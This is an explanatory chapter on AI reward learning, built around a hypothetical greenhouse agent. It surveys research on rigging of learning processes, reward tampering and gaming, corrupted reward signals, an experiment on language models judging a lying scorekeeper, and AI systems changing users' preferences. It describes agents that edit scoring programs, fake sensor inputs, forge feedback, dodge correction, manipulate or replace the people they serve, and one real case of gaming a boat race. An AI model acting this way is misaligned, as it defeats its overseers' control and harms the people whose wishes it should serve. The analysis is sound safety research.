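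To apply this to any process ρ, the designers choose a *default policy*, π₀, which stands for what the agent would have done in the imagined case. They then define the correct reward function in each environment by

P(R | μ, η) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h, ρ)

This means working out which histories the default policy would have produced in environment μ and applying the old learning rule to them. The agent's actual actions don't appear in the formula. In the gridworld, the default policy was to walk east three times, which leads to the mother, so her answer became the standard.

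The choice of default policy therefore determines whose feedback the agent learns from. The gridworld also leaves out the difficulty of estimating something that never happens, because the mother's answer is fixed and the agent can hear it by walking up to her. A greenhouse agent told to follow what the grower would have typed without it has to predict how the grower's winter would have gone in a greenhouse with no agent. It can never observe that winter, so nothing it sees can directly correct a bad prediction. The longer the agent runs, the more the real winter differs from the one it has to predict.

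Corrections also have less authority under this rule. Suppose the grower types "you're overwatering the seedlings". Without the agent, there would have been no overwatering and no complaint. The agent can still treat the complaint as evidence that the grower dislikes wet soil, and use it to infer what the grower would have typed about watering. But the complaint isn't an instruction, and an agent with a poor model of the imagined winter might give it little weight.

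The phrase "if we had never turned you on" is also vague. If a power cut had kept the agent off, the grower might have written about the power cut. If the designers had lost confidence in the project, they might have put a different reward function in the envelope, or none. If they had run another agent instead, that agent might have forged the note. Designers have to choose one of these cases and describe it in terms the agent's model of the world can represent.

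Armstrong and colleagues claim the guarantee only for an agent that properly obeys the instruction. They acknowledge that even a rule such as "ask a parent" requires definitions of "asking" and "parent". Providing these could require solving the symbol grounding problem, which is how to connect a symbol to the thing in the world it stands for. Getting an agent to locate the sender behind a terminal is a similar problem.

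They also describe an algebraic repair that makes a process unriggable without making it uninfluenceable. Whenever an action would shift the agent's average reward function, the method adds a correction that cancels the shift, much as indifference methods compensate an agent for a change of goal. Suppose the default action always leads to reward function A, while another action leads to A or B with equal probability. After the repair, the observation that used to select B gives 0.5A + 0.5B, and the one that used to select A gives 1.5A − 0.5B. The average is A again, but the agent can now be rewarded for avoiding B, which wasn't one of the original goals.

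### Whether Bayesian learning already prevents rigging

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, described another sure sacrifice in a comment on *Why we want unbiased learning processes*. An agent can give a person heroin or ask first. If it gives the heroin, it will see a look of ecstasy and conclude that giving is worth 5 and asking 7. If it asks, the person will refuse, and it will conclude that giving is worth −1 and asking 1. Asking is better under both conclusions, but the agent values each action by the conclusion that action leads to, so it compares 5 with 1 and gives the heroin. It felt wrong to Shah that the agent knows in advance how each action will change its conclusion.

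An agent that applies Bayes' rule consistently can't plan like this. If it knows that heroin would produce the same look whatever the person wants, the look isn't evidence of what the person wants. A comment on *uninfluenceable agents* imagines an optimist such as Russell or Hadfield-Menell responding to the theory that of course the starting state should fix the goal, because that is how value learning works. Assistance games have this structure, since a random draw fixes the person's goal before anyone acts.

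Armstrong (2016) argues in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* that inverse reinforcement learning and its cooperative version remain vulnerable to manipulation. Consider a machine that models people as perfectly rational and can predict and manipulate them. It could force a person to confirm that an easily maximised goal is the right one. Giving the machine a wider range of models of people wouldn't remove the incentive to manipulate, because it would also try to steer which model it ended up with.

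Christiano disagreed in the comments: "I literally cannot construct any Bayesian agent that exhibits this behavior." He argued that a machine that recognises it caused the person's words won't treat them as evidence of what the person wants, while one that doesn't recognise this has no reason to try to produce them. He could find only two ways to get the bad behaviour, and he thought nobody would use either. Designers could specify directly how the machine updates on what people say, instead of giving it a model of why they say it, or they could give it a model in which its own actions determine the person's preferences.

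The grower's two "heat" messages show how this works. When both were sincere, they raised the agent's belief in "crop-minded" from 1/2 to about 0.88. Now suppose the agent wrote both messages itself. They would then have appeared with probability 1 for either kind of grower, so Bayes' rule gives

1 × 0.5 / (1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.5

An agent that ignores its own influence would still calculate 0.88. Whether it would also *plan* to write the messages depends on what it expects beforehand:

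| Agent | Belief after two forged messages | Sees an advantage in forging |
|---|---|---|
| Knows that forging controls the messages, and discounts them | 0.5 | No |
| Doesn't know that it can control the messages | 0.88 | No |
| Knows that forging controls the messages, but takes them at face value | 0.88 | Yes |

The agent in the middle row expects any two messages to leave its belief at 0.5 on average, because they are as likely to say "don't heat" as "heat". It could still forge messages by accident and be badly misled. The agent in the last row predicts that forging will raise its belief to 0.88. Heating is worth 1 if the grower cares more about the crop and −1 if the grower cares more about the bill, so after forging this agent expects 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76 from heating, compared with 0 at a belief of 0.5.

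Influence is usually partial. Suppose the agent shows the grower a photograph of frosted leaves, which raises the probability of typing "heat" to 0.9 for a crop-minded grower and 0.7 for a bill-minded one. If the grower types "heat", an agent that accounts for the photograph's effect raises its probability that the grower is crop-minded only from 0.5 to about 0.56. If the grower types "don't heat", that probability drops to 0.25. The grower types "heat" with probability 0.8 and "don't heat" with probability 0.2, so the average is still 0.5. The agent therefore can't expect to shift its belief in either direction by choosing the photograph. But the figures 0.9 and 0.7 are part of the message model, so designers have to get them right too.

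Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher in the discussion, identified the structure behind the bad case, in which the machine uses one model to predict what the person will say and a separate one to interpret it. In Taylor's example, the person likes heroin with probability 0.4, and the interpreting model assumes that people report their preference correctly 80 per cent of the time, whether or not they have just had heroin. Heroin is worth 5 to someone who likes it and −5 to someone who doesn't. A machine that uses only the interpreting model expects a value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1 from giving the person heroin, so it doesn't give it.

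If the machine also has a second model, which correctly predicts that anyone given heroin will say they like it, then the machine can predict how the interpreting model will respond to that statement. The interpreting model will raise the probability that the person really likes it from 0.4 to about 0.73. The machine therefore calculates an expected value of about 2.3 for giving heroin, and gives it. Taylor considered this a strange design that nobody had advocated for learning human values.

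The combination of two models that Taylor described may be less strange in practice. A reward model interprets ratings, usually without allowing for how the agent influenced the raters. If developers keep retraining it while the agent works, and the agent can predict both the ratings and the retraining, the system has both models. An agent that can't predict these things, or doesn't plan that far ahead, has no incentive to steer what the reward model learns.

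Armstrong rejected Taylor's reconstruction and gave a case that needs no contradiction between models. Suppose the machine assumes that people always choose rationally, and predicts that someone forced to take heroin will then choose to take more. It can reconcile the two by concluding that people like heroin *when someone forces it on them*. On this account, people had the preference from the start, so forcing heroin on them satisfies the preference without changing it. Similarly, a machine that threatens someone with a gun until they report perfect happiness might conclude that people enjoy such threats.

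Christiano is right that a consistent Bayesian has no motive to steer beliefs about the person's preferences if its model places those preferences beyond its influence. Armstrong's case shows that the agent can do the same harm without that motive if its message model treats coerced behaviour as sincere. Christiano replied that an agent with a bad enough model will perform badly anyway, and that building a good one may be impossible. Both therefore accept that the protection depends on a message model that nobody yet knows how to write. They disagree about whether the resulting failure is manipulation or an ordinary modelling error, though this distinction matters less to the person harmed.

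### What the definitions leave out

Both definitions restrict how the agent acquires its goal, but not what the goal is. Suppose designers fix the reward function as the number of times the grower smiles. The agent can't influence which reward function it has, so the process is uninfluenceable. But the agent can still influence the grower, and giving the grower a drug that causes constant smiling would earn more reward than growing a good tomato crop. To exclude this, the theory would have to represent the grower's state of mind separately from the rest of the environment and limit the agent's incentives to change it.

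Whether a learning process satisfies the definitions also depends on the agent's prior, which may be false. If an agent assumes that its actions can't affect the terminal, its learning process can satisfy them even though the real terminal is easy to rewire. The agent could still corrupt the messages by accident, and its false assumption may make it behave oddly or wastefully.

Armstrong and colleagues also point out that if people can modify the learning process while the agent is running, the process will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent may be able to influence the modification. But people who discover in February that they specified the message model badly will want to modify it. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore get a great deal right before they switch the agent on. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable"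 but easier to change, and leave that to later research.

Designers could also constrain the environment before redesigning the learner. They could keep the greenhouse agent off the computer that handles the terminal and limit what it may send to the grower. This doesn't require a theory of what the grower would otherwise have typed. This approach becomes harder as the agent's job expands, because an agent that answers the grower's questions all winter needs to send messages, and any of them could affect what the grower types next.

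## Corrupting the signal

Keeping the greenhouse agent off the terminal's computer protects only part of the system between the grower and the agent. A nightly score also depends on the thermometer, the program that turns readings into numbers, and the stored messages from which the agent learned what to value. The agent could interfere with any of these without contacting the grower.

### Three targets for tampering

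Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering from gaming. An agent *games* a reward function when it exploits a mistake in the function without changing it. If the greenhouse score counts nights above 5 °C, an agent that holds the air at 5.1 °C while the seedlings rot from damp is gaming the score. An agent *tampers* when it changes the process that determines the score. It can tamper with the reward function itself, the function's input, or the feedback that trains the function.

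Everitt and Hutter illustrate these on a small board where an agent moves rocks and diamonds around. At each step, the reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there.

In one version, two squares on the board set the value of each diamond and each rock, starting at +1 and −1 respectively. Each value changes sign when the agent stands on its square. The agent earns the most by stepping on the rock square once and then filling the goal area with both rocks and diamonds. The greenhouse agent does the same thing when it edits the scoring program.

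Another version allows tampering with the input. The reward program sees only the agent's square and the eight around it, and the agent can visit a square that adds a fake diamond to this view, like a picture taped in front of a camera. The agent fills the view with fakes and walks to the goal area, where the program counts them as real. If the agent sees through the same camera, the fakes block its own view too, so it does best to explore first and memorise the route. An agent that needs its camera therefore has some reason to keep the lens clear, but it loses that reason if the reward program has a separate camera.

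In the version with feedback, the agent has to find out what the user wants. It can ask an expert, who answers correctly, or a fool, who approves of everything. Everitt and Hutter simplify this to a case where the user wants diamonds, the expert has told the agent so, and the agent has two actions left. A search for a diamond succeeds one time in four, so two searches earn 0.5 on average. A search for a rock always succeeds. The agent can instead visit the fool, who here always answers "rock", and then fetch a rock. A reward model that treats the latest answer as correct gives this plan a reward of 1, so the agent prefers it, and the user gets a rock they didn't want.

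That example counts as tampering because the agent chooses who supplies the feedback, even though no equipment breaks and the fool may be sincere. In a more blatant imagined case, an AI runs a city government and learns from residents' answers on a web form. The AI discovers that it can submit as many forms as it likes, and soon uses them to approve all its own actions, including submitting the forms.

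An agent can also tamper with the channel by blocking feedback. Suppose the expert and the fool chase the agent around the board. If the agent judges the future by its present reward function and foresees that feedback would change its later behaviour, it runs from both of them. Once one of them catches it, it adopts that one's goal and from then on runs only from the other. Such an agent has a reason to cut the terminal's cable even though it isn't trying to raise the signal.

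Designers can isolate or encrypt the vulnerable parts, but Everitt and Hutter don't expect such defences to keep holding as agents become more capable. They prefer to ask whether an agent has any reason to attack those parts.

### Finding the incentive in a diagram

A *causal influence diagram* shows the agent's decisions, the events they affect and the quantity the agent maximises. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another, except that an arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. For a reward maximiser in the greenhouse, the diagram would include two routes to the score:

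heating decision → temperature → score

editing decision → scoring program → score

The designers want the agent to use the first route, but it might also gain through the second, by changing the program. An observation-utility agent lacks the second route because it scores every future with its current program.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turn this reading of a diagram into a theorem for a single decision. They define an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X by a thought experiment. Everything else stays as it would be under the agent's best policy, but X takes the value that some decision d would have given it, written X_d. The agent has the incentive if, for every optimal policy,

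expected utility with X set to X_d ≠ ordinary expected utility

They prove that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility. Both halves of the chain are necessary. The agent has no such incentive to control the outdoor temperature, even though it affects the gas bill, because the agent can't change the weather. It also has no such incentive to change the colour of the terminal's casing, which it can do, because the colour doesn't affect its utility.

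If the diagram has no such chain, the agent has no incentive to control X, whatever the probabilities and payoffs. If it has one, some probabilities and payoffs would create the incentive, but the real ones might not. For example, an agent gains nothing by editing a scoring program that already gives every night the maximum score.

Everitt and Hutter add a distinction that matters for sensors. Sometimes every route from X to the utility passes through one of the agent's own later decisions, as in

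thermometer reading → next heating decision → temperature → utility

If an agent benefits from a thermometer reading only through what it learns, it has a reason to repair the thermometer but not to fake the reading. If the reading also directly affects the agent's score, the agent may gain by faking it. Everitt and Hutter count only this second incentive as a tampering incentive.

The method depends on an accurate diagram. A designer who forgets that the scoring program runs on the same computer as the heater controls will leave out the most important arrow. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams also don't show how strong an incentive is and are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time. A diagram that shows no incentive to tamper with the terminal doesn't rule out accidents, since the agent could still crush the terminal's cable while moving a heater.

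### True reward and observed reward

Once something has corrupted the signal, by accident or design, the agent has to work with what it receives. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give each state s a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1. A corruption function C connects them:

observed reward in s = C_s(true reward in s)

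C may leave the reward unchanged in most states. One example is a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, where C turns every true reward into 1. The model also covers gaming the reward. In a boat-racing game, a real agent learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which earned it a high observed reward even though it lost every race.

Random noise is an easier problem than corruption because it averages out when the agent visits a state many times. The robot in the shower observes a reward of 1 every time, so repeated visits don't reveal the error.

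### Two buttons and a scorekeeper

A game in Nik Khah (2026), *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, shows why more observations may not help. Exactly one of two buttons, M and W, gives a point per press, and a scorekeeper reports each result. For the first four rounds, M gives the points and the reports are accurate. After that, the buttons may swap, the scorekeeper may permanently switch to reporting the opposite of every result, or both or neither may happen.

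| | Honest scorekeeper | Lying scorekeeper |
|---|---|---|
| No swap | M pays, and the reports favour M | M pays, but the reports favour W |
| Swap | W pays, and the reports favour W | W pays, but the reports favour M |

Suppose that from round 5 onwards the reports favour W. Either the buttons have swapped or the scorekeeper is lying, and both explanations predict every later report exactly. If a swap has a probability of 10 per cent and lying has an independent probability of 2 per cent, Bayes' rule gives

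0.10 × 0.98 / (0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 0.84

The player should therefore be 84 per cent sure that the scorekeeper is honest. A million more rounds would not change this figure, because it depends only on the two probabilities the player started with. A scorekeeper who lied only occasionally would be easier to catch, because the reports would contradict one another.

The same example shows how much the player can lose. Over the next ten rounds, a player who always presses W earns 10 points if the buttons have swapped and 0 if the scorekeeper is lying. Pressing each button five times earns 5 either way. Any other split earns less than 5 in one of the two cases, and the player can't tell which case applies.

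Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of this. An agent's *regret* is the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the facts from the start. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function hides the change. The agent observes the same thing in both worlds, so it behaves the same way, and the more true reward it gets in one world, the less it gets in the other.

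They don't find this surprising, because allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between what the agent observes and what is true. Designers therefore have to assume something about how the channel can fail.

### When the agent knows the signal may be corrupt

Everitt and colleagues test whether modest assumptions are enough for an agent to do well if it treats reward as evidence and does not aim to inflate it. They assume favourable conditions, in which only a few states are corrupt, high true rewards are common, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. They compare an agent that maximises observed reward with a Bayesian agent that maximises its best estimate of true reward.

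In the worst case, both agents do almost as badly as possible. With n states that might be corrupt, each agent loses an average of 1 − 1/n per step, or 0.99 if n is 100. The Bayesian agent explores, picks the state whose observed reward best indicates a high true reward, and stays there. If that state is corrupt, the agent can't tell from its experience.

The result is about the worst case, and an agent with well-chosen prior beliefs could do much better on average. But it limits the possible guarantees for value learners and similar designs, because an agent that sees no advantage in forging messages can still receive a false one and believe it.

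An agent can partly protect itself by choosing at random among all the states that look good enough, rather than choosing the best-looking one. Everitt and colleagues show that if at most 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt, this reduces the worst-case loss to about 0.06 per step under the same conditions. The method works only when uncorrupted states with high reward greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

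### Evidence from other places

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it. The robot's only evidence about standing in the shower therefore comes from a sensor that short-circuits there. If the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is a good idea, the short circuit couldn't affect the answer.

Everitt and colleagues give an example with two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, where the agent knows that at most one state corrupts its observations. An ordinary learner observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, or one observation could be wrong and the true rewards could be 0 and 0 or 1 and 1. If the agent can instead observe both states' rewards from each state, and both times sees 0 for the first and 1 for the second, the true rewards must be 0 and 1, because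 any other rewards would mean that both states corrupt its observations.

Suppose at most q states corrupt the rewards the agent observes from them. The agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each reward either from a state it knows to be safe or from more than 2q different states. With q = 3, seven states are enough, because at least four of them show the correct reward and the agent can accept the majority value.

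Some kinds of evidence meet this condition more easily than others. A person can evaluate any situation while the agent is back in a secure laboratory, and stories about what people value can reach the agent almost anywhere. Watching a person act is less useful, because each action mostly shows what the person thinks of nearby options. Everitt and colleagues construct an assistance game in which the agent always misperceives the person's action in one state and wrongly concludes that the person wants to stay there. No other state provides evidence that would correct this mistake.

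These guarantees cover faults that depend on where the agent is, such as a wet sensor, but not mistakes about a subject that recur wherever the agent asks about it, such as a grower's habit of mistaking spider mite damage for thirst. Seven messages through one faulty terminal also don't count as seven sources.

### Giving language models a verified record

A second source helps only if the agent uses it properly. Nik Khah tested this by adding a *verified record* to the button game. The record states what one round actually paid and what the scorekeeper reported for that round. A lying scorekeeper in this game lies in every round from round 5 on, so one record from round 5 or 6 shows whether the scorekeeper is honest (the two figures match) or lying (they differ).

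The models read the rules, the record and the log of reports, and answered with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning. Nik Khah used 64 versions of the game in four styles: a terse log, meeting minutes, a story and a sports commentary. With the control conditions and a second question, this came to 10,240 prompts per model. The table shows how often each model judged the scorekeeper correctly when it had the record:

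| What had happened | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84% | 62% | 74% |
| The buttons had swapped | 76% | 42% | 52% |
| The scorekeeper was lying | 93% | 100% | over 99% |
| Both | 94% | 100% | over 99% |

The models nearly always detected a lying scorekeeper, but they often flagged an honest one as lying. The larger Qwen model made this mistake 38 per cent of the time when nothing had changed and 58 per cent when the buttons had swapped. Nik Khah had predicted 35 per cent for the second case.

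Some of these errors may come from difficulty in following the game. To check, Nik Khah replaced the record with a sentence that stated the answer. When nothing had changed, the larger Qwen model then got every case right, so its 38 per cent error rate with the record is good evidence that it misused the record. When the buttons had swapped, it scored only 89 per cent and Llama 74 per cent, both below the 90 per cent minimum Nik Khah had set in advance. When nothing had changed, Llama's accuracy fell from 96 to 71 per cent if the prompt contained the record as well as the answer, although the record supported the answer. A smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, couldn't follow the game well enough for its results to count.

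Details unrelated to honesty affected the verdicts. The larger Qwen model judged an honest scorekeeper to be honest about 33 percentage points less often when the record came from round 6 instead of round 5. Llama did so 21 to 32 percentage points less often when the letter for "honest" came second. Neither detail changed any model's accuracy on liars by more than 3.5 percentage points.

Models that identified a liar usually failed to act on it. In the second question, the player chose between two new buttons after the same scorekeeper reported what they paid. If the scorekeeper is lying, the player should choose the button that the scorekeeper says pays nothing. In games where the models had correctly identified a liar when asked separately, the Qwen models chose that button only 12 to 20 per cent of the time, and Llama chose it 37 to 44 per cent of the time.

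All these models are far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, and a model that reasons before answering might make neither mistake. But the first mistake would be serious in an agent that acted on its own judgments. If the grower really changed their mind about the heating, the agent might decide that the terminal was faulty and do the opposite of what the grower typed, even after a check had shown that the terminal worked.

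### What a second source adds

The agent can't use the terminal's messages to confirm that the terminal works properly, because a message saying so passes through the same machinery as every other message. The agent can notice garbled text or contradictions, but from the terminal alone it can't distinguish a grower who has changed their mind from a fault that consistently reverses what the grower types.

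A telephone call could help the agent tell whether the terminal is working correctly or is faulty. Suppose the agent is 84 per cent sure that the terminal is working correctly, as in the button game, and that a call gives the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time whether or not the terminal is faulty. The agent's confidence rises to about 99 per cent if the call matches the terminal's answer, and falls to about 22 per cent if it doesn't. But if the call runs through the same faulty computer, which reverses its answer too, the two answers will match almost regardless of what the grower wants, so the agent should stay at about 84 per cent.

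Two sources are also too few for a majority. When they disagree, the agent learns that something is wrong but not which source to believe, unless it has a reason to trust one more than the other. Designers can add a third source or name one that always prevails, but then they no longer rely on a single designated channel. They also have to judge which sources could fail together, and the agent can't learn that just by counting how often the sources agree.

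## Changing or replacing the sender

Phoning the grower can reveal a faulty terminal, but not that the agent has spent the winter changing the grower's mind, because the grower will sincerely give the same answer by phone as by keyboard. If the agent has instead put someone else at the keyboard, every message will accurately report what that person wants. In both cases the channel works, but it no longer carries the preferences that the designers meant the agent to serve.

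### Five kinds of influence

An agent that talks to people can't avoid affecting what they type. Some of this influence is a large part of its usefulness, and some of it would defeat the purpose of asking anyone. In the greenhouse, the main kinds look like this:

| Kind of influence | Example | May the agent do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | It reports that the back room fell to 3 °C last night | Yes |
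| Persuading | It argues that saving the seedlings is worth another £40 of gas | Yes, openly and with reasons the grower can check |
| Deceiving | It reports 3 °C when the thermometer reads 9 °C | No |
| Altering preferences | It praises the grower for accepting smaller harvests until the grower stops wanting a large one | Only if the grower asked for the change beforehand |
| Replacing the sender | It gives the terminal's password to a neighbour who asks for very little | No, because only the grower may hand over control |

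These answers follow from the agent's job, which is to serve what the grower wants. Accurate information may reverse what the grower types, but the new message is better evidence of the grower's wishes because the grower now understands the greenhouse more accurately. A false reading makes the message worse evidence. If the grower types "heat" because they believe the seedlings are freezing, the agent learns little about what they want when the greenhouse is actually at 9 °C. Persuasion can make the evidence better or worse, since an agent can mislead with true statements by choosing only those that favour one answer. The grower therefore needs to know that the agent is arguing for something, and the agent has to accept a refusal.

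An agent can change a person's preferences without sending any message. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person and a robot cooking together in a video game. The person wants a high score and likes serving soup, but comes to enjoy any task by doing it. Each onion the person puts in a pot moves their preference for handling onions halfway to its maximum of 1, so it rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. Each soup takes three onions but is served only once, so someone who likes handling onions gets more enjoyment from each soup than someone who likes serving it. A robot that maximises the person's enjoyment could block the plates until the person gives up on serving and starts handling onions.

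Asking beforehand settles some cases. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a chatbot that encourages a discouraged user to keep learning a language. The chatbot tries to change what the user feels like doing, but for a goal the user chose. Society also allows some deliberate shaping of people's preferences that nobody requested. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite moral education and public health campaigns against smoking, and note that medical ethics distinguishes people's own preferences from those formed under coercion or illness. One reason to hold the greenhouse agent to a stricter rule than a school is that the agent's goal depends on what the grower wants, so it has a stake in the result, whereas a school's purpose stays the same whatever its pupils come to want.

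### Wyeth's reply

Wyeth, who argued for an agent that obeys a terminal, doubts that a takeover of the terminal adds a new kind of problem. The reply has three steps:

1. When the terminal changes hands, the agent can treat the change as an inconsistency in what the terminal wants over time.
2. Human preferences are already inconsistent, partly because other people and institutions have shaped them.
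3. An agent that can extract a sound goal from one person's inconsistent preferences could therefore deal with a takeover in the same way.

For the first step, Wyeth imagines a violent case in which a newcomer pushes the previous user's body out of the chair. The user's preferences then change very abruptly, and Wyeth thinks a formal theory could describe the jump. But if the agent influences the grower a little each day from November to March, there will be no jump to find, because each day's messages will be consistent with the previous day's.

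Influence can even make the sender more coherent. A grower torn between the crop and the gas bill sends contradictory messages, but the contradictions stop if the grower learns to want only that the lamp stays on. An agent that measures success by how well a single utility function fits the messages therefore gains by simplifying the grower's preferences. It would need some other standard to recognise this as damage.

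The second step is hard to deny. Advertisers, for example, already optimise human preferences by testing many messages to find the one that works. The objection to Wyeth therefore has to rest on a difference between advertisers and the agent, which is that the agent gets its own goal from the person it influences. A gas company that persuades the grower to heat more still wants to sell gas afterwards, so it has no use for a grower who wants nothing. The agent, by contrast, would benefit from any change that made the grower easy to satisfy. Also, most of the influence of family and culture happened before anyone switched the agent on, so the agent's choices can't affect it.

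Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how this affects the third step. Suppose the agent combines the terminal's messages over 1,000 days, weighting each day equally. It can score 6 out of 10 on the grower's wishes, and 10 out of 10 on the neighbour's by leaving a lamp on. If the grower keeps the terminal throughout, the agent scores 6 a day. If the agent gives the neighbour the password after 100 days, nine-tenths of the combined goal will come from the neighbour, and the lamp alone will score 0.9 × 10 = 9 a day. The agent prefers to give the neighbour the password because this way of combining messages is riggable.

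Wyeth's careful design, which judges plans by the current user's utility function, would avoid this because the grower objects to the takeover. Wyeth also wants the agent to let the grower's preferences change as the grower learns more, but not to manipulate the grower into changing them. These requirements are sensible, but they don't follow from a theory of coherence. The agent needs to know which influences to respect before it can turn the messages into a goal, and it can't settle that question for its own influence by cleaning up old data.

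### A model of preferences that change

Suppose Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Carroll and colleagues use this case to ask which of a person's preferences an assistant should serve when those preferences change. The question does not arise in the standard assistance game, because the person's goal, θ, never changes.

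Their model is called a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It has five parts:

- a set of states of the world, s;
- a set of *cognitive states* of the person, θ, which include preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects the person's judgement;
- a set of actions for the agent, a;
- a rule that gives the probability of the next s and the next θ, given the present ones and the agent's action;
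- for each θ, a reward function R_θ, which scores every step as a person in that cognitive state would score it.

The agent's action can therefore change the person as well as the world, and the same step can get different scores under different cognitive states. To add up the scores along a history, designers have to choose which cognitive state θ to use for scoring each step.

θ includes beliefs because current reward-learning methods don't separate them from preferences. Carroll and colleagues agree that it seems strange to say the grower's preferences have changed when the grower learns that gas has become cheaper and asks for more heat. But if beliefs were moved out of θ, designers would still have to choose how the agent should judge each step. They would have to specify, for instance, that it should judge each step as the person would with accurate beliefs, or the agent could gain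 by deceiving the person.

### Three verdicts on Bob

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes Bob a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary state. His two cognitive states give these scores:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy-minded Bob | −100 | 100 |

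Bob starts in his ordinary state. The next table gives the total score of each policy over two steps and over five, according to which Bob is the judge:

| Judge | Two steps, never show | Two steps, always show | Five steps, never show | Five steps, always show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 20 | −200 | 50 | −500 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 20 | 0 | 50 | 300 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 20 | 200 | 50 | 500 |

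The initial Bob always rejects the conspiracy theories, and the final Bob always approves of them. The current Bob's verdict depends on how far ahead the system plans. He gives the first conspiracy theory −100 and each later one 100, so converting him is worthwhile only if the system plans over at least three steps. The final Bob would approve even if the system had only one step, because Bob has already changed by the time he judges the theory.

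The initial standard gives the result most people would want here, but only because of Bob's starting preferences. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his preferences, the system will keep him one. If he later loses interest by chance, the system will try to convert him back, whatever he wants by then. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking him again periodically may not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask to remain one. The greenhouse rule that the grower must agree to a change beforehand has the same weakness.

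One possible defense of the current standard, that converting Bob is better because he gains more than he loses, assumes that the scores are right and also that scores from different versions of Bob measure the same thing and can be added. Adding the scores also gives each version a reason to exaggerate, which Carroll and colleagues compare to strategic voting. Ordinary Bob, told that his −100 will be outweighed, could change it to −1,000. Conspiracy-minded Bob could then raise his own score, and the model sets no limit on how far either could go.

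Another example has the same scores and probabilities. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. Tired Diana doesn't want the nudge. Once she is energised, she wants to be nudged, even at times when she will be tired and won't want it. Most people would approve of nudging Diana much more readily than of converting Bob, although some would call the nudge paternalistic. But a formula that uses only the scores and probabilities must give the same result for both.

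The difference between them must lie in something the scores leave out, perhaps how the change happens or what Diana thinks of being someone who changes in that way. Designers could try to add this information, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that they could collect all of it. In the current model, a person can't directly score a change from one cognitive state to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest allowing this in later work, which would let Bob object to the conversion itself.

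### Eight standards and their failures

The paper compares eight standards in all and tests them on several small examples, including one adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In that example, a character named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He won't pursue this ambition unless his AI assistant motivates him, and once he becomes a poet, he will dislike being one.

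| Standard | Who judges each step | What the agent does to Bob | What the agent does to Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at that moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final | The person at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry until the last step |
| Initial | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been without the agent | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
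| Constrained real-time | The person at that moment, but the agent may not alter how their cognitive state develops | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | The person at that moment, and the agent plans only one step | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged | One cognitive state that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every cognitive state the person could reach | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

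Derek's case shows that an agent can have a reason to change people even when their later preferences don't count. Under the initial standard, the agent pursues Derek's ambition, and doing so turns him into someone who hates the result. The agent then keeps him in that situation, which he now rates at −10 per step.

Planning only a short way ahead doesn't reliably prevent harmful influence either. It rules out schemes that take many steps and can remove the incentive for others, as with Bob over two steps. But a recommender system that looks only one step ahead will serve clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust later. A system with a longer horizon can account for that loss, and Carroll and colleagues report that this was one of YouTube's motives for trying longer horizons. However, a longer horizon also restores the incentive to convert Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove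 a general version of this result for cases with two cognitive states, where actions have predictable results and the change can't be reversed. If the person's long-run average score after the change is higher than the best available without it, an agent following the real-time standard will bring about the change once it plans far enough ahead.

The last standard in the table is the paper's own proposal. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* if, for every cognitive state θ that the person could reach,

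expected total of R_θ under π ≥ expected total of R_θ under doing nothing

The agent then picks a policy from this group that can't be improved for one cognitive state without making it worse for another. This allows influence that every version of the person would welcome. In Bob's case, however, the agent can only do nothing, because ordinary Bob rates every alternative lower. The constrained standard is also so restrictive that the greenhouse agent can't even give the grower some free evenings if the grower would use them to discover a love of orchids.

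Both of these standards and the model's definition of influence need a definition of "doing nothing". Influence means any difference between how the person's cognitive state develops with the agent and how it would have developed without it, whether or not the agent benefits. Defining "doing nothing" is difficult in the same way as describing what the grower would have typed if the agent had never been switched on.

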